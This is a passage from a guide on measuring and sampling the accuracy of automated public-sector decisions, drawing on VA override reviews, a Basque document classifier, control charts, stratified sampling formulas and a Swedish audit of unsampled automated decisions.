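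The override rate is the hardest to interpret, because a high rate can mean that either the system or the officials are performing badly. It is hard to tell which from the count, as the experience of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) shows. Its claims processors use a program with fixed rules that calculates ratings and displays warnings, and they may override both. They decide every case themselves, so the cases are not processed automatically, but the program records overrides in much the same way. The VA inspector general's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) estimated that staff made 50,800 overrides between April and September 2024, and it examined a sample of 244.

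For three of the five types of override, the inspector general agreed with the staff in all 46 sampled cases. For the other two types, an estimated 37% of the overrides were unwarranted or lacked a valid justification. About 5,200 of these were unwarranted. In another 4,700, the official was right to override but did not adequately explain why. Such gaps were to be expected, because VA had never published what a valid justification should contain. The result for the first three types is less reliable than it sounds, because the sample included only 10 of roughly 11,400 overrides of one type.

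For one of those three types, changes to the rating that the program calculates, the inspector general had found all 24 overrides in its sample warranted. In a separate evaluation the following year, VA's own staff judged only about 64% of such overrides accurate. Chance cannot plausibly explain so wide a gap. The two teams may have applied different standards, or the overrides may have changed. A dashboard that only counts overrides cannot show whether they were right, so someone has to review a sample of them using written criteria.

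A low override rate is just as ambiguous. If officials replace 1% of the system's proposals, the system may be very good, or the officials may be approving whatever appears on the screen. The dashboard can also show how long officials spend on each case, how much their override rates differ on similar cases, and how often a second reviewer disagrees with the first. The EDPS checklist includes indicators such as operators' reaction time, their rates of agreement and the share of errors they detect. None of these measures is conclusive. For example, an experienced official can be both fast and right. But if someone approves 300 leases a day without any changes, the supervisor should have a colleague recheck some of them.

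The same screen should show the number of cases per reviewer. VA OIG's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) concerns one official whose job was to review decisions before releasing them. Thousands of faulty authorisations by one person ought to have stood out in a simple count. A VA official has since testified that new monitoring flags unusually high production rates and triggers extra quality reviews, according to The Nimitz Group's *Faster, Better, or Both?*, a newsletter on a congressional hearing in April 2026.

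### Confidence bands in Gipuzkoa

The provincial council of Gipuzkoa, in Spain's Basque Country, uses a machine-learning system called ERREKA to classify incoming documents. ERREKA determines which department receives each document and does not decide entitlements, so an error usually causes a delay rather than a financial loss. Kum's *Spanish local body turns to AI to automate 1.6 million annual requests* reports that staff previously classified up to 100,000 entries a year by hand, which took about 8,300 hours, and that about 8% of these entries ended in errors or reassignments.

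ERREKA sorts documents into three bands by confidence. It sends high-confidence documents straight to a department. An official approves medium-confidence documents with a single click, and staff classify low-confidence ones by hand, as before. The council first ran the system alongside the normal process for seven months, on more than 19,000 entries. Since its launch in October 2025, the system has classified nearly 80% of entries automatically, with an overall accuracy of 93.4%.

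The dashboard should show accuracy for each band separately, because a supervisor most needs to know how often the system is wrong in the high band, where nobody checks its decisions. A person classifies the documents in the low band and sees those in the middle band. If the system handles 80,000 entries a year automatically and is 93.4% accurate on them, it sends about 5,300 to the wrong place. If its errors are concentrated in the lower bands and it is 99% accurate in the high band, it sends 800 to the wrong place. The overall accuracy could be the same in both cases.

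The comparison with the old process is also less certain than it appears. An accuracy of 93.4% means that 6.6% of classifications were wrong, compared with errors and reassignments in about 8% of cases before. That is a modest improvement, if the council counted both in the same way. The saving in staff time is much larger. The accuracy figure for the middle band may also be too high, because officials can easily approve a suggestion with a single click. If the council counts every approved suggestion as correct, inattentive officials will raise the reported accuracy.

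### The queue of referred cases

A system can be accurate in the cases it decides and still make life worse for the people it refers. GovInsider's *The human-review queue is the next digital divide*, an opinion piece by the mathematics educator Roney Lima do Nascimento, argues that automation can create a fast lane for standard cases and a slow one for people with variable incomes, unusual addresses or mixed documents. It proposes six measures for the queue:

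- **Referral rate,** broken down by service, case type, language, channel and area, and by characteristics such as ethnicity where the law allows.
- **Time to the first meaningful action by a person,** with the median, the 90th percentile and the age of the oldest open case. An automatic receipt does not count.
- **Reviewer capacity,** meaning open cases per qualified reviewer, expected arrivals, cases completed, and the share waiting for a specialist.
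- **What happens during the wait,** such as whether a benefit stops or a deadline keeps running.
- **Reversal rate,** the share of cases in which the reviewer changes the system's suggested route or decision (an override, in the terms used here).
- **Abandonment and repeat referral,** which covers people who withdraw, stop responding or come back with the same problem.

Capacity gives the earliest warning of the six. If the housing agency refers 2,500 cases a month and its officials can complete 2,400, the queue grows by 100 a month. Hardly anyone will notice in the first month, but after a year 1,200 cases are waiting, and officials need two weeks to clear them before they reach a new applicant's. The time figures would show this too, but only once the agency already has a backlog. Waiting times don't show when a queue is getting shorter because people are giving up, but the abandonment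 figure does.

Do Nascimento adds a "safe-hold" rule, under which the agency should normally suspend any harm to the applicant while a case waits for a person. Nobody should lose a benefit or miss a deadline because the system was uncertain. The rule works well for someone who already receives the housing supplement and whose renewal goes to an official, because the agency can keep paying, though it may have to recover some overpayments later. The rule does much less for a new applicant, who has no payment to protect and still owes rent. For new applicants, the agency needs a maximum waiting time, or perhaps a provisional payment.

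He also recommends a 30-day trial before launch, using past cases or real ones that the system processes in parallel without effect. The agency would measure daily referrals, capacity, waiting times and reversals. It would then set a maximum age for the queue and decide whether to add staff, change the confidence threshold or pause the automation if the queue exceeds it. The six measures and the trial are one author's proposal, and the piece contains no evidence that they shorten waiting times. Most of the measures are easy to try, however, because a good decision log already contains the data.

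### When is a rise more than chance?

Suppose officials at the housing agency check a sample of 400 automatic decisions every month, usually find about 8 errors, and one month find 13. The system may have become worse, or the sample may have happened to include more of the bad decisions. A *control chart*, a tool from industrial quality control, helps officials distinguish between the two by plotting each month's error rate against a limit that chance alone would rarely exceed.

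The usual limit lies three standard deviations above the normal rate. For a share *p* of errors among *n* checked cases, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With a normal error rate of 2% and 400 cases, the calculation is:

√(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 400) = 0.007

0.02 + 3 × 0.007 = 0.041

The upper limit is therefore 4.1%, or 16.4 errors in 400 cases, so 17 or more errors in a month trigger an alarm. Thirteen errors are no reason to stop the system, but the supervisor should still read the 13 files in case they have something in common.

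With the error rate steady at 2%, the chart would raise a false alarm in about one month in 300, or once in 25 years. A limit that produces so few false alarms also misses real changes. The landlord's 200 faulty leases would double the error rate to 4%, but the chart would have only about a 43% chance of raising an alarm in any given month. Pooling three months of checks would lower the limit to 3.2% and catch the doubling about nine times in ten, but only at the end of the quarter. A breakdown by landlord might reveal the same fault within days. The chart is better at detecting a small deterioration across many kinds of cases.

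Here the formula gives a lower limit below zero, so the chart can never raise an alarm for too few errors. A supervisor should still be suspicious of a month with very few. At a true error rate of 2%, officials who check 400 cases a month would find no errors about once in 3,000 months. If that happens, either the system has improved a great deal or the officials have stopped finding its errors.

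The chart also raises an alarm only when the error rate departs from its normal level. If the lease reader had misread this landlord's leases from the first day, the errors would be part of the normal 2%, and there would be no alarm. Even at that rate, around 200 decisions a month are wrong. The process owner has to decide whether that is acceptable, because a formula can't determine it.

Differences between offices or groups need the same caution. GAO's *Veterans' Disability Benefits* (2014) examined how VA used a sample of claims from each of its 57 regional offices to rank them by the accuracy of their decisions. GAO concluded that the top-ranked office might not differ meaningfully from any of the next 34. If a dashboard ranks municipalities without showing margins of error, managers may reward differences that are due to chance.

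### Errors per case or per issue

The error rate also depends on what the agency counts as one decision. A veteran can claim compensation for several medical conditions at once, each of which VA calls an issue. At a House committee hearing on 15 April 2026, Margarita Devlin, a senior VA benefits official, said that accuracy was over 94%, the highest in two years. Representative Tim Kennedy objected that this was the accuracy per issue and that the accuracy per claim was 83.31%, according to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026). About one in 17 issues and one in six claims were therefore decided wrongly.

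Both can be true because a claim is right only if every issue in it is right. If a claim contains three issues, each with a 94% chance of being right, and errors occur independently, the whole claim has an 83% chance of being right (0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94). The close match with VA's figure is partly luck. According to GAO, the average claim in 2013 contained 4.9 issues, and at that number the same calculation gives only 74%. Errors probably cluster in difficult claims, which leaves more claims free of them. At the time of GAO's review, VA also counted errors differently on the two measures. The per-claim measure included only errors that affected the veteran's current payment, while the per-issue measure also included some that might never affect a payment.

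The periods may differ as well. GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* gives an accuracy per issue of 93.95% over twelve months. Cohen (2026), a member of Congress writing to the head of VA, cited a claim-based accuracy of 81.73% over three months, taken from the department's dashboard of 28 February. Anyone comparing the two figures should first check that they describe the same claims.

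At the hearing, Sandra Flint, another VA official, defended the per-issue measure because it shows where the problems are, whereas a per-claim score marks the whole claim wrong for a single mistake. That is a good reason to use the per-issue measure for fixing problems. But a veteran receives one payment for all conditions together, and the per-issue measure does not show how many veterans got an entirely correct decision. The housing agency should report both measures. Counting errors in income, household size and rent separately would show what goes wrong, and counting whole cases with errors would show how many tenants are affected.

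The dashboard could also count money, but a dollar figure would miss errors that have not yet led to avoidable payments. In the inspector general's sample, 96 of VA's overrides were unwarranted, but only 12 had so far led to such payments, totaling about $67,200. Most of the others could still affect payments or cause unnecessary examinations later.

VA's figures do not show whether automation has made its decisions better. GovCIO Media credits AI-assisted tools with the rise in accuracy, but a single average for all claims does not separate the effect of the tools from that of training, staffing or easier claims. Cohen asked the department how many claims were AI-assisted, how many of those had quality errors and how many went to review or appeal. An agency that records the route of each case can answer such questions in minutes. It would still have to compare similar claims, since the software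 may well be given the simpler ones.

### Whether anyone uses it

VA already had a dashboard of overrides when its inspector general began the review. Managers and quality teams at the regional offices did not use it for oversight, and some staff did not know it existed. Each report could cover at most 90 days, although some of the data went back to 2017, and the dashboard did not show whether anyone had reviewed an override. It also included overrides that officials had undone before they finished the case. The inspector general excluded an estimated 5,400 of about 56,000 recorded overrides because the final decisions did not reflect them.

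A separate screen listed overrides waiting for review, and one office had more than 15,000 of them. A manager said there was no good way to filter the list and staff had to go through it one page at a time. The quality teams became responsible for reviewing overrides in 2018, but VA dropped the procedure a year later, after its analysis suggested that most overrides were correct, and the list kept growing. VA now plans to replace the dashboard by the end of 2026.

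Better software would fix some of these faults, such as the 90-day limit, but the agency would still need to assign someone to check the dashboard. For each indicator, it should specify who reads it, how often, and what that person must do when the indicator crosses a threshold. At the housing agency, for example, if there were 17 errors in a month, the supervisor might have to group the files by cause within a week and report to the process owner.

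VA's staff did not use the dashboard, so its history does not show how many errors such a tool helps people find. The housing agency could test its own dashboard by inserting a known fault, such as the landlord's leases, into last year's decision log and replaying the months to a supervisor who does not know what the fault is. The agency would then count how many weeks pass in the replay before the supervisor notices the fault.

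## How many cases should be checked, and which ones?

An agency needs to check about 750 randomly chosen cases to measure an error rate of about 2% to within one percentage point, whether it decides 10,000 cases a month or a million. A sample of this size can still miss a small group of people for whom the system is often wrong, so the agency should draw extra cases from groups it has reason to worry about. It can also check the cases that look most suspicious, but it has to keep those results out of the error rate.

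### The margin of error

In March, officials at the housing agency rechecked 400 of the 10,000 automatic decisions and found 8 wrong, or 2%. A different 400 cases from the same month might have contained 5 errors, or 12. The true rate could therefore be somewhat lower or higher than 2%, and the *margin of error* states by how much. For a random sample, the usual formula is:

margin = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

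Here *p* is the share of errors in the sample, *n* is the number of cases checked, and *z* depends on how sure the agency wants to be (1.96 for 95% confidence). The margin for March is 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 400) = 0.014, which puts the error rate between 0.6% and 3.4%. "95% confidence" means that if the agency drew many such samples and calculated a range from each, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate.

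The formula works badly when officials find few errors. For 2 errors in 400 cases it gives a range from −0.2% to 1.2%, and an error rate cannot be negative. Lu (2020), in *Estimating Instrument Performance*, a guide to testing detectors from the US standards institute NIST, warns that this simple range can be inappropriate even when the sample is fairly large. A better choice is the Wilson interval, for which NIST's *Confidence intervals* gives the formula:

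limits = (*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For March, the Wilson interval runs from 1.0% to 3.9%, so the estimate of 200 wrong decisions in the month could mean anywhere between 100 and 390. This range accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled. If reviewers overlook half of the errors, the whole range will be too low, and checking more cases in the same way will not correct it.

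### From the margin to the sample size

The agency can also start from the margin it wants and work out how many cases to check. Lu gives the formula:

*n* = *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ margin²

If the expected error rate is 2%, estimating it to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes 1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.01² = 753 cases. Because the formula divides by the square of the margin, halving the margin to half a point quadruples the sample to about 3,000 cases.

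The agency has to put an error rate into the formula before it has measured one. The European Commission's *Guidance on sampling methods for audit authorities* (2017), written for the auditors who check spending from EU funds, suggests using last year's rate, a small pilot sample or, failing both, professional judgment. If the guess is too low, the result will be less precise than planned. For example, if the true rate is 5%, the 750 cases give a margin of 1.6 points instead of one.

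The formula does not include the total number of decisions. The total matters only when the sample is a sizeable part of it, because officials then check much of the total and need a smaller sample. The agency can then divide the formula's result, *n*, by 1 + (*n* − 1)/*N*, where *N* is the total. For the housing agency's 10,000 cases, this lowers the sample from 753 to about 700.

People often advise agencies to check a fixed share of cases instead. The EDPS checklist includes having a defined sampling rate and gives 10% of the total as an example. The table compares such a rule with the sample size the formula requires at an error rate of 2% and 95% confidence.

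| Decisions a month | Cases needed for ±1 point | Cases in a 10% sample | Margin of the 10% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | about 300 | 50 | ±3.7 points |
| 10,000 | about 700 | 1,000 | ±0.8 points |
| 1,000,000 | about 750 | 100,000 | ±0.08 points |

A small agency that checks 50 of its 500 decisions checks far too few. If 10 of the 500 are wrong, the sample will contain none of them about one time in three. A large agency that pays for 100,000 reviews learns its error rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, which is more precise than almost any decision about the system could require.

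In EU law on auditing the same funds, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023) sets a 10% minimum only when auditors sample from fewer than 300 items and do not calculate a margin of error. Larger populations require a statistical sample, whose size is not set as a fixed share of the population.

Checking a fixed share of cases is also a poor way to correct individual decisions, because an agency that checks 10% of its cases will find only about 10% of its errors, however many cases it has. There is a better reason to check more cases in larger systems. A system with a million decisions a month probably serves more kinds of people than one with 500, and each kind may need its own sample. The agency can then decide how many cases to draw from each group, instead of checking a flat 10% overall.

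### When officials find no errors

If officials check 300 random cases and find no errors, the simple formula gives a margin of zero, as if the system were perfect. Surgeons have the same problem when they report a series of operations without a death. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them of a rule now known as the *rule of three*. If no events occur in *n* cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence range is 3/*n*, provided that *n* is above 30.

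For 300 cases the limit is 1%. If 1% of decisions were wrong, each randomly drawn case would have a 99% chance of being right, and the chance of drawing 300 right ones in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher error rate would make such a run less likely. The housing agency could therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 100 of its 10,000 decisions were wrong. After 50 cases without an error, it could only say that the error rate was below 6%, or about 600 decisions.

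### Drawing the cases by lot

These formulas hold only if the cases are chosen at random. An official who takes the first 400 files on a Monday will over-represent people who apply at the weekend, and one who picks "typical" files will avoid the awkward ones. The agency should list all of the month's automatic decisions from the decision log and use a random number generator to select the cases. This doesn't require special software, and the EU regulation mentions Excel by name.

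Some of the chosen files will be incomplete. The regulation lets fund auditors replace or exclude an item in exceptional cases when its supporting documents are unavailable. A benefits agency should be more careful. If the log lacks the lease that the system read, the agency cannot show that the decision was right, and a reviewer who skips the file without reporting it leaves out a case in which something went wrong. The supervisor should count such files separately and report the error rate both with and without them.

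An agency that keeps its files in regional offices may prefer to draw ten offices first and then 40 cases from each. Cases from the same office tend to resemble each other, so these 400 cases usually contain less information than 400 drawn from the whole country. The European Court of Auditors' *Assurance model* tells its auditors to increase the sample by 20% when they draw it in two stages. An agency with a central decision log has little reason to use two-stage sampling.

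### A small group with many errors

About 200 of the housing agency's 10,000 monthly cases come from self-employed applicants, whose income varies. Suppose the system gets 20% of these cases wrong, compared with fewer than 2% of the others. Those 40 wrong decisions are a serious problem for the self-employed but add only 0.4 percentage points to the overall error rate.

A random sample of 400 covers 4% of all cases, so it will contain about 8 self-employed applicants. Each of the 40 wrong decisions has a 96% chance of being left out, and the chance that all 40 are left out is about 0.96⁴⁰, or 20%. The officials will therefore see none of these errors in about one month out of five. In about another third of months they will see exactly one, which will look like an isolated mistake.

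If officials instead draw 100 of the 200 self-employed cases, the chance of missing all 40 errors is almost zero. Even a sample of 20 would include at least one error 99 times in 100, but checking 100 also lets officials estimate the group's error rate to within about 6 points, enough to show that it is far above 2%.

Statisticians call this *stratified sampling*. The agency divides its cases into groups, known as strata, so that each case belongs to exactly one, and draws a random sample within each. Suppose it keeps the total at 400 and finds the following:

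| Group | Cases in the month | Checked | Found wrong | Error rate | Estimated wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 200 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 40 |
| Everyone else | 9,800 | 300 | 5 | 1.7% | 163 |
| All | 10,000 | 400 | 25 | 2.0% | 203 |

The 2.0% in the last row is not 25 divided by 400. That would give 6.25%, three times too high, because the self-employed make up a quarter of the sample but only a fiftieth of the cases. The agency has to weight each group's error rate by the group's share of all cases:

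overall rate = (200/10,000) × 20% + (9,800/10,000) × 1.7% = 2.0%

Drawing a quarter of the sample from the self-employed barely reduces overall precision. The margin of error for the whole month is still about 1.4 points.

How many cases should come from each group depends on the purpose. If the agency draws in proportion to size, it takes 8 self-employed cases out of 400. If it wants the most precise overall rate, it can use a formula named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman:

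*n*ₕ = *n* × *N*ₕ*S*ₕ ÷ (sum of *N*ₕ*S*ₕ over all groups), where *S*ₕ = √(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ))

*N*ₕ is the number of cases in a group and *p*ₕ is its expected error rate. Under the formula, groups get more reviews if they are large or their results are hard to predict. For the self-employed, *N*ₕ*S*ₕ is 200 × 0.4 = 80. For everyone else it is about 1,242. The self-employed therefore get 400 × 80/1,322, or about 24 reviews. That is three times their proportional share, but the margin of error for their error rate would still be about 15 percentage points. An agency that wants to know how it treats the self-employed has to set the number of reviews for that group first, as the housing agency did when it set aside 100.

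Minimum sample sizes set in rules can mislead. The EU regulation requires at least three items from each randomly sampled group. That may be enough for combining the groups into one total, but if 20% of a group's decisions are wrong, a sample of three will contain no errors about half the time.

Stratification requires somebody to think of the groups beforehand, and no formula removes that drawback. Before the heating error came to light, nobody had a reason to single out that landlord's leases. The agency can start with the breakdowns on the dashboard and add refusals and unusual kinds of income. Under the EDPS checklist, samples should cover both positive and negative outcomes. The agency also needs a random sample of everyone else, because an unexpected fault can only turn up there.

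When the general sample suggests that a new group may have a high error rate, officials should draw fresh cases from that group to check. Suppose three of the month's eight errors come from one small municipality. The supervisor noticed the municipality because of those three errors, so counting them again as evidence would exaggerate its error rate. Drawing a separate sample of 100 cases for each of ten groups would mean 1,000 reviews a month. An agency that cannot do that many could check one or two groups each month in turn.

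### Cases that look wrong

The supervisor can also pick cases that look odd, such as those with low confidence in the rent, an income just under the limit, or a payment far above last year's. Suppose officials check the 400 most suspicious cases of the month and find 60 errors. That is many more than the 8 found in the random sample, and 60 tenants get a correction.

But the 15% is not the system's error rate. If the agency projected it to all 10,000 cases, it would report 1,500 wrong decisions when there are about 200. Weighting worked for the self-employed, but it cannot correct this estimate because the other 9,600 cases had no chance of selection, so the sample contains no information about them. Comparing risk-based results over time is also misleading. The share of errors will rise when the supervisor gets better at spotting bad cases and fall once the agency has repaired the obvious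 faults, but neither change shows how often the system is wrong in cases that look normal.

The European Commission guidance lets auditors examine a complementary sample from a risky area if they think the random sample has missed it. They report any errors found in the complementary sample separately and leave them out of the error rate, but they must still analyse the types of error and recommend how to correct them.

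Officials can also use the random sample to test the criteria for suspicion, by checking how many of the errors in it the criteria would have flagged. If they would have flagged 2 out of 8, the criteria may be missing most errors, although with so few errors the true share flagged could be anywhere from 7% to 59%. After a year, the agency will have nearly a hundred errors to judge by.

An agency can combine the two approaches by giving suspicious cases a higher chance of selection while leaving every other case some chance. Suppose each of the 400 suspicious cases has a 50% chance and each of the others 2%. Every error found among the suspicious cases then counts as 2, and every error found among the rest counts as 50. If officials find 30 errors among the suspicious cases and 3 among the rest, the estimate is 60 + 150 = 210 wrong decisions. The weakness of this method is that finding just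 one more error among the ordinary-looking cases would have raised the estimate by 50.

The EDPS briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends sampling by representative criteria that reveal differences between groups, and checking high-risk or low-confidence cases more closely. A sample full of low-confidence cases is not representative, so simply adding up the errors would be misleading. The agency can follow both recommendations if it records each case's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly.

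Auditors of public money often make a payment's chance of selection proportional to its amount, which the EU regulation offers as a standard method. A payment of €400 is then twice as likely to be sampled as one of €200. This suits audits that estimate how much money was paid in error. It would be a serious mistake for an agency that also refuses applications, because a refused applicant receives €0 and so has no chance of selection. The regulation puts items with zero or negative amounts into a separate population, for which auditors calculate no error rate. Under such a method, the housing agency could wrongly refuse hundreds of families without affecting its reported error rate, so it needs to sample refusals separately.

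### Checking more after bad results and less after good ones

EU fund auditors check more cases when they consider a system less reliable. Under the 2023 regulation, they should use a confidence level of at least 60% if they rate the system's reliability as high, and at least 90% if they rate it as low. The corresponding values of *z* are 0.84 and 1.64. With an expected error rate of 2% and a margin of error of one percentage point, the housing agency would need to check about 140 cases for 60% confidence and about 530 for 90%.

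At 60% confidence, however, the range misses the true rate four times in ten. Fund auditors can accept this more easily because they get part of their assurance from examining the management systems directly. An agency that relied on its sample alone would take a bigger risk. The regulation also lets auditors check only 50 items for programmes with good ratings. Those items are funded projects, often large ones, and the auditors measure error in euros. At a 2% error rate, a sample of 50 benefit decisions would contain no errors more than a third of the time.

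A rule for tightening or relaxing checks needs a tolerated error rate to compare the results with. Suppose the process owner has set it at 3%. In March the measured rate was 2%, but the range went up to 3.9%, so the agency can't tell whether it met the standard. The 2017 guidance works through a similar case. Auditors examine 60 projects and estimate an error of 1.5% with a margin of 0.9 points, so the upper limit is 2.4%, above the tolerated 2%. They put the 1.5% into the sample size formula, which now gives 78 projects, so they examine 18 more and recalculate with all 78.

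Enlarging the sample is reasonable if the auditors settle the procedure in advance. If an agency does it only when it dislikes the result, a system that fails may pass on the second check, but one that passes by luck is never rechecked, so the results will look better than they should. Enlarging the sample can also become impractical. According to the guidance, the required number of cases grows extremely large when the expected error rate is close to the tolerated one. To tell an error rate of 2.9% from one of 3%, the housing agency would have to read over 9,000 of its 10,000 cases. It would do better to accept that the system is near the limit and look for faults to repair.

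An agency needs stronger evidence to reduce its checks than the absence of an alarm. In an example from Lu's guide, a detector is supposed to succeed in 95% of trials. If testers run 20 trials and reject the detector only when it succeeds in 16 or fewer, a detector with a true success rate of 80% will still pass 41% of the time. Small samples often fail to prove a fault, so an agency that cuts its checks whenever it has no proof of one will cut them too soon. It should wait until the whole range for the error rate lies below the tolerated rate. At the housing agency, three months with 8 errors each would be just enough, because 24 errors in 1,200 cases put the upper limit at 2.96%.

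The agency might then halve the monthly sample to 200, but it would take longer to notice a rise in the error rate. NIST's *Sample sizes required* treats detecting such a rise as a test of whether an error rate has moved away from a known value by a given amount. If the agency accepts a false alarm in one test out of twenty, it needs about 690 cases for a 90% chance of noticing a rise from 2% to 4%. Checking that many takes less than two months at 400 cases a month and about three and a half months at 200.

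The agency should go back to checking 400 or more cases as soon as it installs a new system version, connects a new data source or gets an alarm on the control chart. A change in the housing law is also a good reason to do so, since past results show little about new rules. The agency should never reduce the random sample to zero, however good the results, because it would then have no way to find out if they got worse.

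If the agency needed only an annual figure, it could spread the checks over the year at 63 cases a month, or about 750 in total. The guidance allows auditors to sample in several periods and says the main advantage is avoiding a rush at the end of the year. It warns that this generally requires more items in total than a single sample, and that a wrong forecast for the later periods can raise the number further. For a supervisor, the better reason to spread the checks is that a fault introduced in January can be found before December.

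### Officials who decide without seeing the machine's answer

In an ordinary check, the reviewer opens a file that already contains the system's decision. If the decision states a rent of €780, the reviewer will probably look for €780 in the lease, find it, and miss a line about heating. The agency can avoid this by giving some cases to officials who do not know what the system decided.

In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, Engstrom and Ho (2020) propose that US federal agencies routinely use *prospective benchmarking* when they introduce AI. An agency that adopts an AI tool sets aside a random set of cases for officials to handle in the conventional way, and compares the results with those of the tool. The Social Security Administration, for example, could switch off Insight, a program that flags possible quality problems, for a random set of disability cases. The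 patent office could do the same with a tool that searches for similar trademarks.

Random selection is essential to the proposal. The Social Security Administration had used a different method, in which software grouped similar cases. It tried to evaluate that method by comparing branches that volunteered to use it with branches that refused. Engstrom and Ho object that the branches that volunteered may have had more committed managers, who could have reduced errors and delays without the software.

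At the housing agency, the comparison can be more direct, because the system can decide a case without issuing the decision. Each month the agency could draw 200 cases at random, record the system's answers without showing them to officials, and have officials decide the same cases from the application and the lease. Suppose the two answers differ in 12 cases. A second official then resolves each disagreement without knowing which answer came from the system, and finds that the system was wrong in 5 cases and the first official in 7, for measured error rates of 2.5% and 3.5%. Officials should also recheck some of the 188 cases in which the answers agreed, since the system and the first official may have made the same mistake.

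This kind of check also measures how often officials are wrong, which an ordinary sample does not. If officials get 3% of cases wrong, a system with a 2% error rate is more accurate than they are, even though 2% may look bad on its own. Having both answers for the same case also saves a lot of work. If the agency let the system decide one group of cases and officials another, it would need about 3,800 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 2% and 3%.

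Engstrom and Ho also expect that a steady supply of human decisions would show when a model has started to drift, and would give the agency a standard to hold a contractor to if it cannot inspect the contractor's software. Making those decisions would keep enough officials in practice to handle cases without the tool.

Engstrom and Ho admit that the method has weaknesses. Officials may be influenced by the tool even when they can't see its answer. If they have worked with Insight for years, they may look for the problems it flags and overlook the rest, so close agreement would make the tool appear better than it is. Engstrom and Ho suggest including people with long experience from before the tool. That works only until those people retire. Officials may also have an interest in the result. Those who fear for their jobs might search unusually hard for errors the tool cannot detect, and those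 who like the tool might copy what they expect it to do. Reviewing in teams makes it harder to skew the result in these ways.

Another objection is that the cases decided by officials lose any advantage the tool offers. At the housing agency, 200 applicants a month wait days for a decision that others get in minutes. This objection becomes stronger as evidence for the system accumulates, which is a reason to use a larger set in the first months and a smaller one later. Engstrom and Ho do not specify how large the set should be or how often the agency should repeat the exercise. The sample size formula gives part of the answer. At an expected rate of 2%, a margin of error of one percentage point requires about 750 cases, or just under four months at 200 a month.

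Canada's immigration department, IRCC, uses rule-based tools that can approve the eligibility of routine work permit applications made inside Canada. According to IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), an ongoing quality check monitors whether officers reach the same positive findings as the tools. The description of the check does not specify whether the cases are chosen at random or whether the officers know what the tool decided. What the officers know matters because they normally receive a spreadsheet with the tool's sorting result for each application, and seeing that an application was classed as routine tells them most of what the tool decided.

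IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* adds that staff routinely review the department's tools to see whether their results are consistent with applications that get a full human review. The tools send complicated applications to officers, so some routine ones must also get a full human review, or the comparison will be between easy cases and hard ones.

IRCC also concludes that its check of the work permit tools "ensures that biases have not been introduced by the tools". Agreement with officers can support the claim that a tool adds no new bias, but it cannot show that the decisions are free of bias, because the officers and the tool may share the same bias. The risk is greater with the department's tool for visitor records, because some of its rules come from machine learning on past files. If officers used to be too strict with one kind of applicant, the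 tool may have learned to send those applicants to the slower queue, and today's officers may see nothing wrong with that.

### People outside the sample, and people it reaches too late

The EDPS briefing raises two objections to relying on samples. Officials review decisions that have already taken effect, so they may find an error only after it has caused harm. And people whose cases are not sampled get no correction, which is especially unfair if the system performs worse for some groups.

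The agency can meet the first objection for the cases it draws by holding them back until an official has checked them. German tax offices may organise their random check this way. For new housing supplements, this would delay decisions for 400 applicants, most of whom did nothing to cause the delay. Delaying a cancellation does not harm the recipient, because the payments continue in the meantime. If the agency cancels 300 supplements a month, it could check all of them before they take effect and sample only the grants afterwards. The 300 would then form a separate group in the calculation, with no margin of error because every case was checked.

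Holding cases back directly helps only the people in the sample. If 200 of the 10,000 decisions are wrong, a random sample of 400 will contain about 8 of them, leaving about 192 uncorrected. But if officials trace the errors they find to a shared cause, such as a misread lease template or a wrong income limit, the agency can search its log for everyone else it affected.

Many errors have no shared cause. If the lease reader misreads a smudged digit in one lease, no pattern in any sample will lead officials to that file, and only the tenant can spot the mistake. A notice stating the rent and income the system used would at least give the tenant a chance to spot it.

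## How well do agencies check automated decisions in practice?

Agencies do not check automated decisions well, according to the auditors who have looked. Swedish agencies that decide millions of cases by computer had stopped checking many of those decisions, or had never checked them. German tax officials do review random cases, as their law requires, but in one state they examined them no more thoroughly than any other case. At a US appeals board, lawyers reviewed random draft decisions for nearly 15 years without any noticeable drop in appeals or reversals.

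Most of these auditors examined whether and how an agency was checking its automated decisions, and they rarely worked out for themselves how many were wrong. Nearly all the systems apply fixed rules, and in the US cases people made the decisions.

### Sweden in 2020: the decisions nobody sampled

The broadest audit is *Automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen* (2020), by Sweden's national audit office, Riksrevisionen. It surveyed 13 agencies that had made 148 million decisions about people and companies in 2019. Computers made 121 million of these without any official taking part. AI made none of them, although three agencies used it to sort incoming information or pick out cases for officials.

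The agencies' survey answers were fairly reassuring. Ten said they checked finished decisions by random sample, and seven said they used risk-based samples. Only two did neither. All but one had found wrong automated decisions, but they had heard about errors from the public or their own case officers almost as often as they had found them through follow-up.

The auditors then examined one type of decision at each of three agencies, which together accounted for 80% of the automated decisions in the survey. The results were much worse.

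| Agency and decision | What it sampled | What it left out | Its reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Insurance Agency, parental benefit | Payments based on officials' decisions | All automated decisions, from July 2020 | Checks aimed at specific risks would find deviations more easily |
| Tax Agency, income tax | A small random sample of decided returns | Returns that taxpayers approved without changes | Tests of the IT system showed that automated decisions were right |
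| Transport Agency, learner's permits | Decisions in which an official had taken part | All fully automated decisions, since 2018 | Earlier samples had never contained an error |

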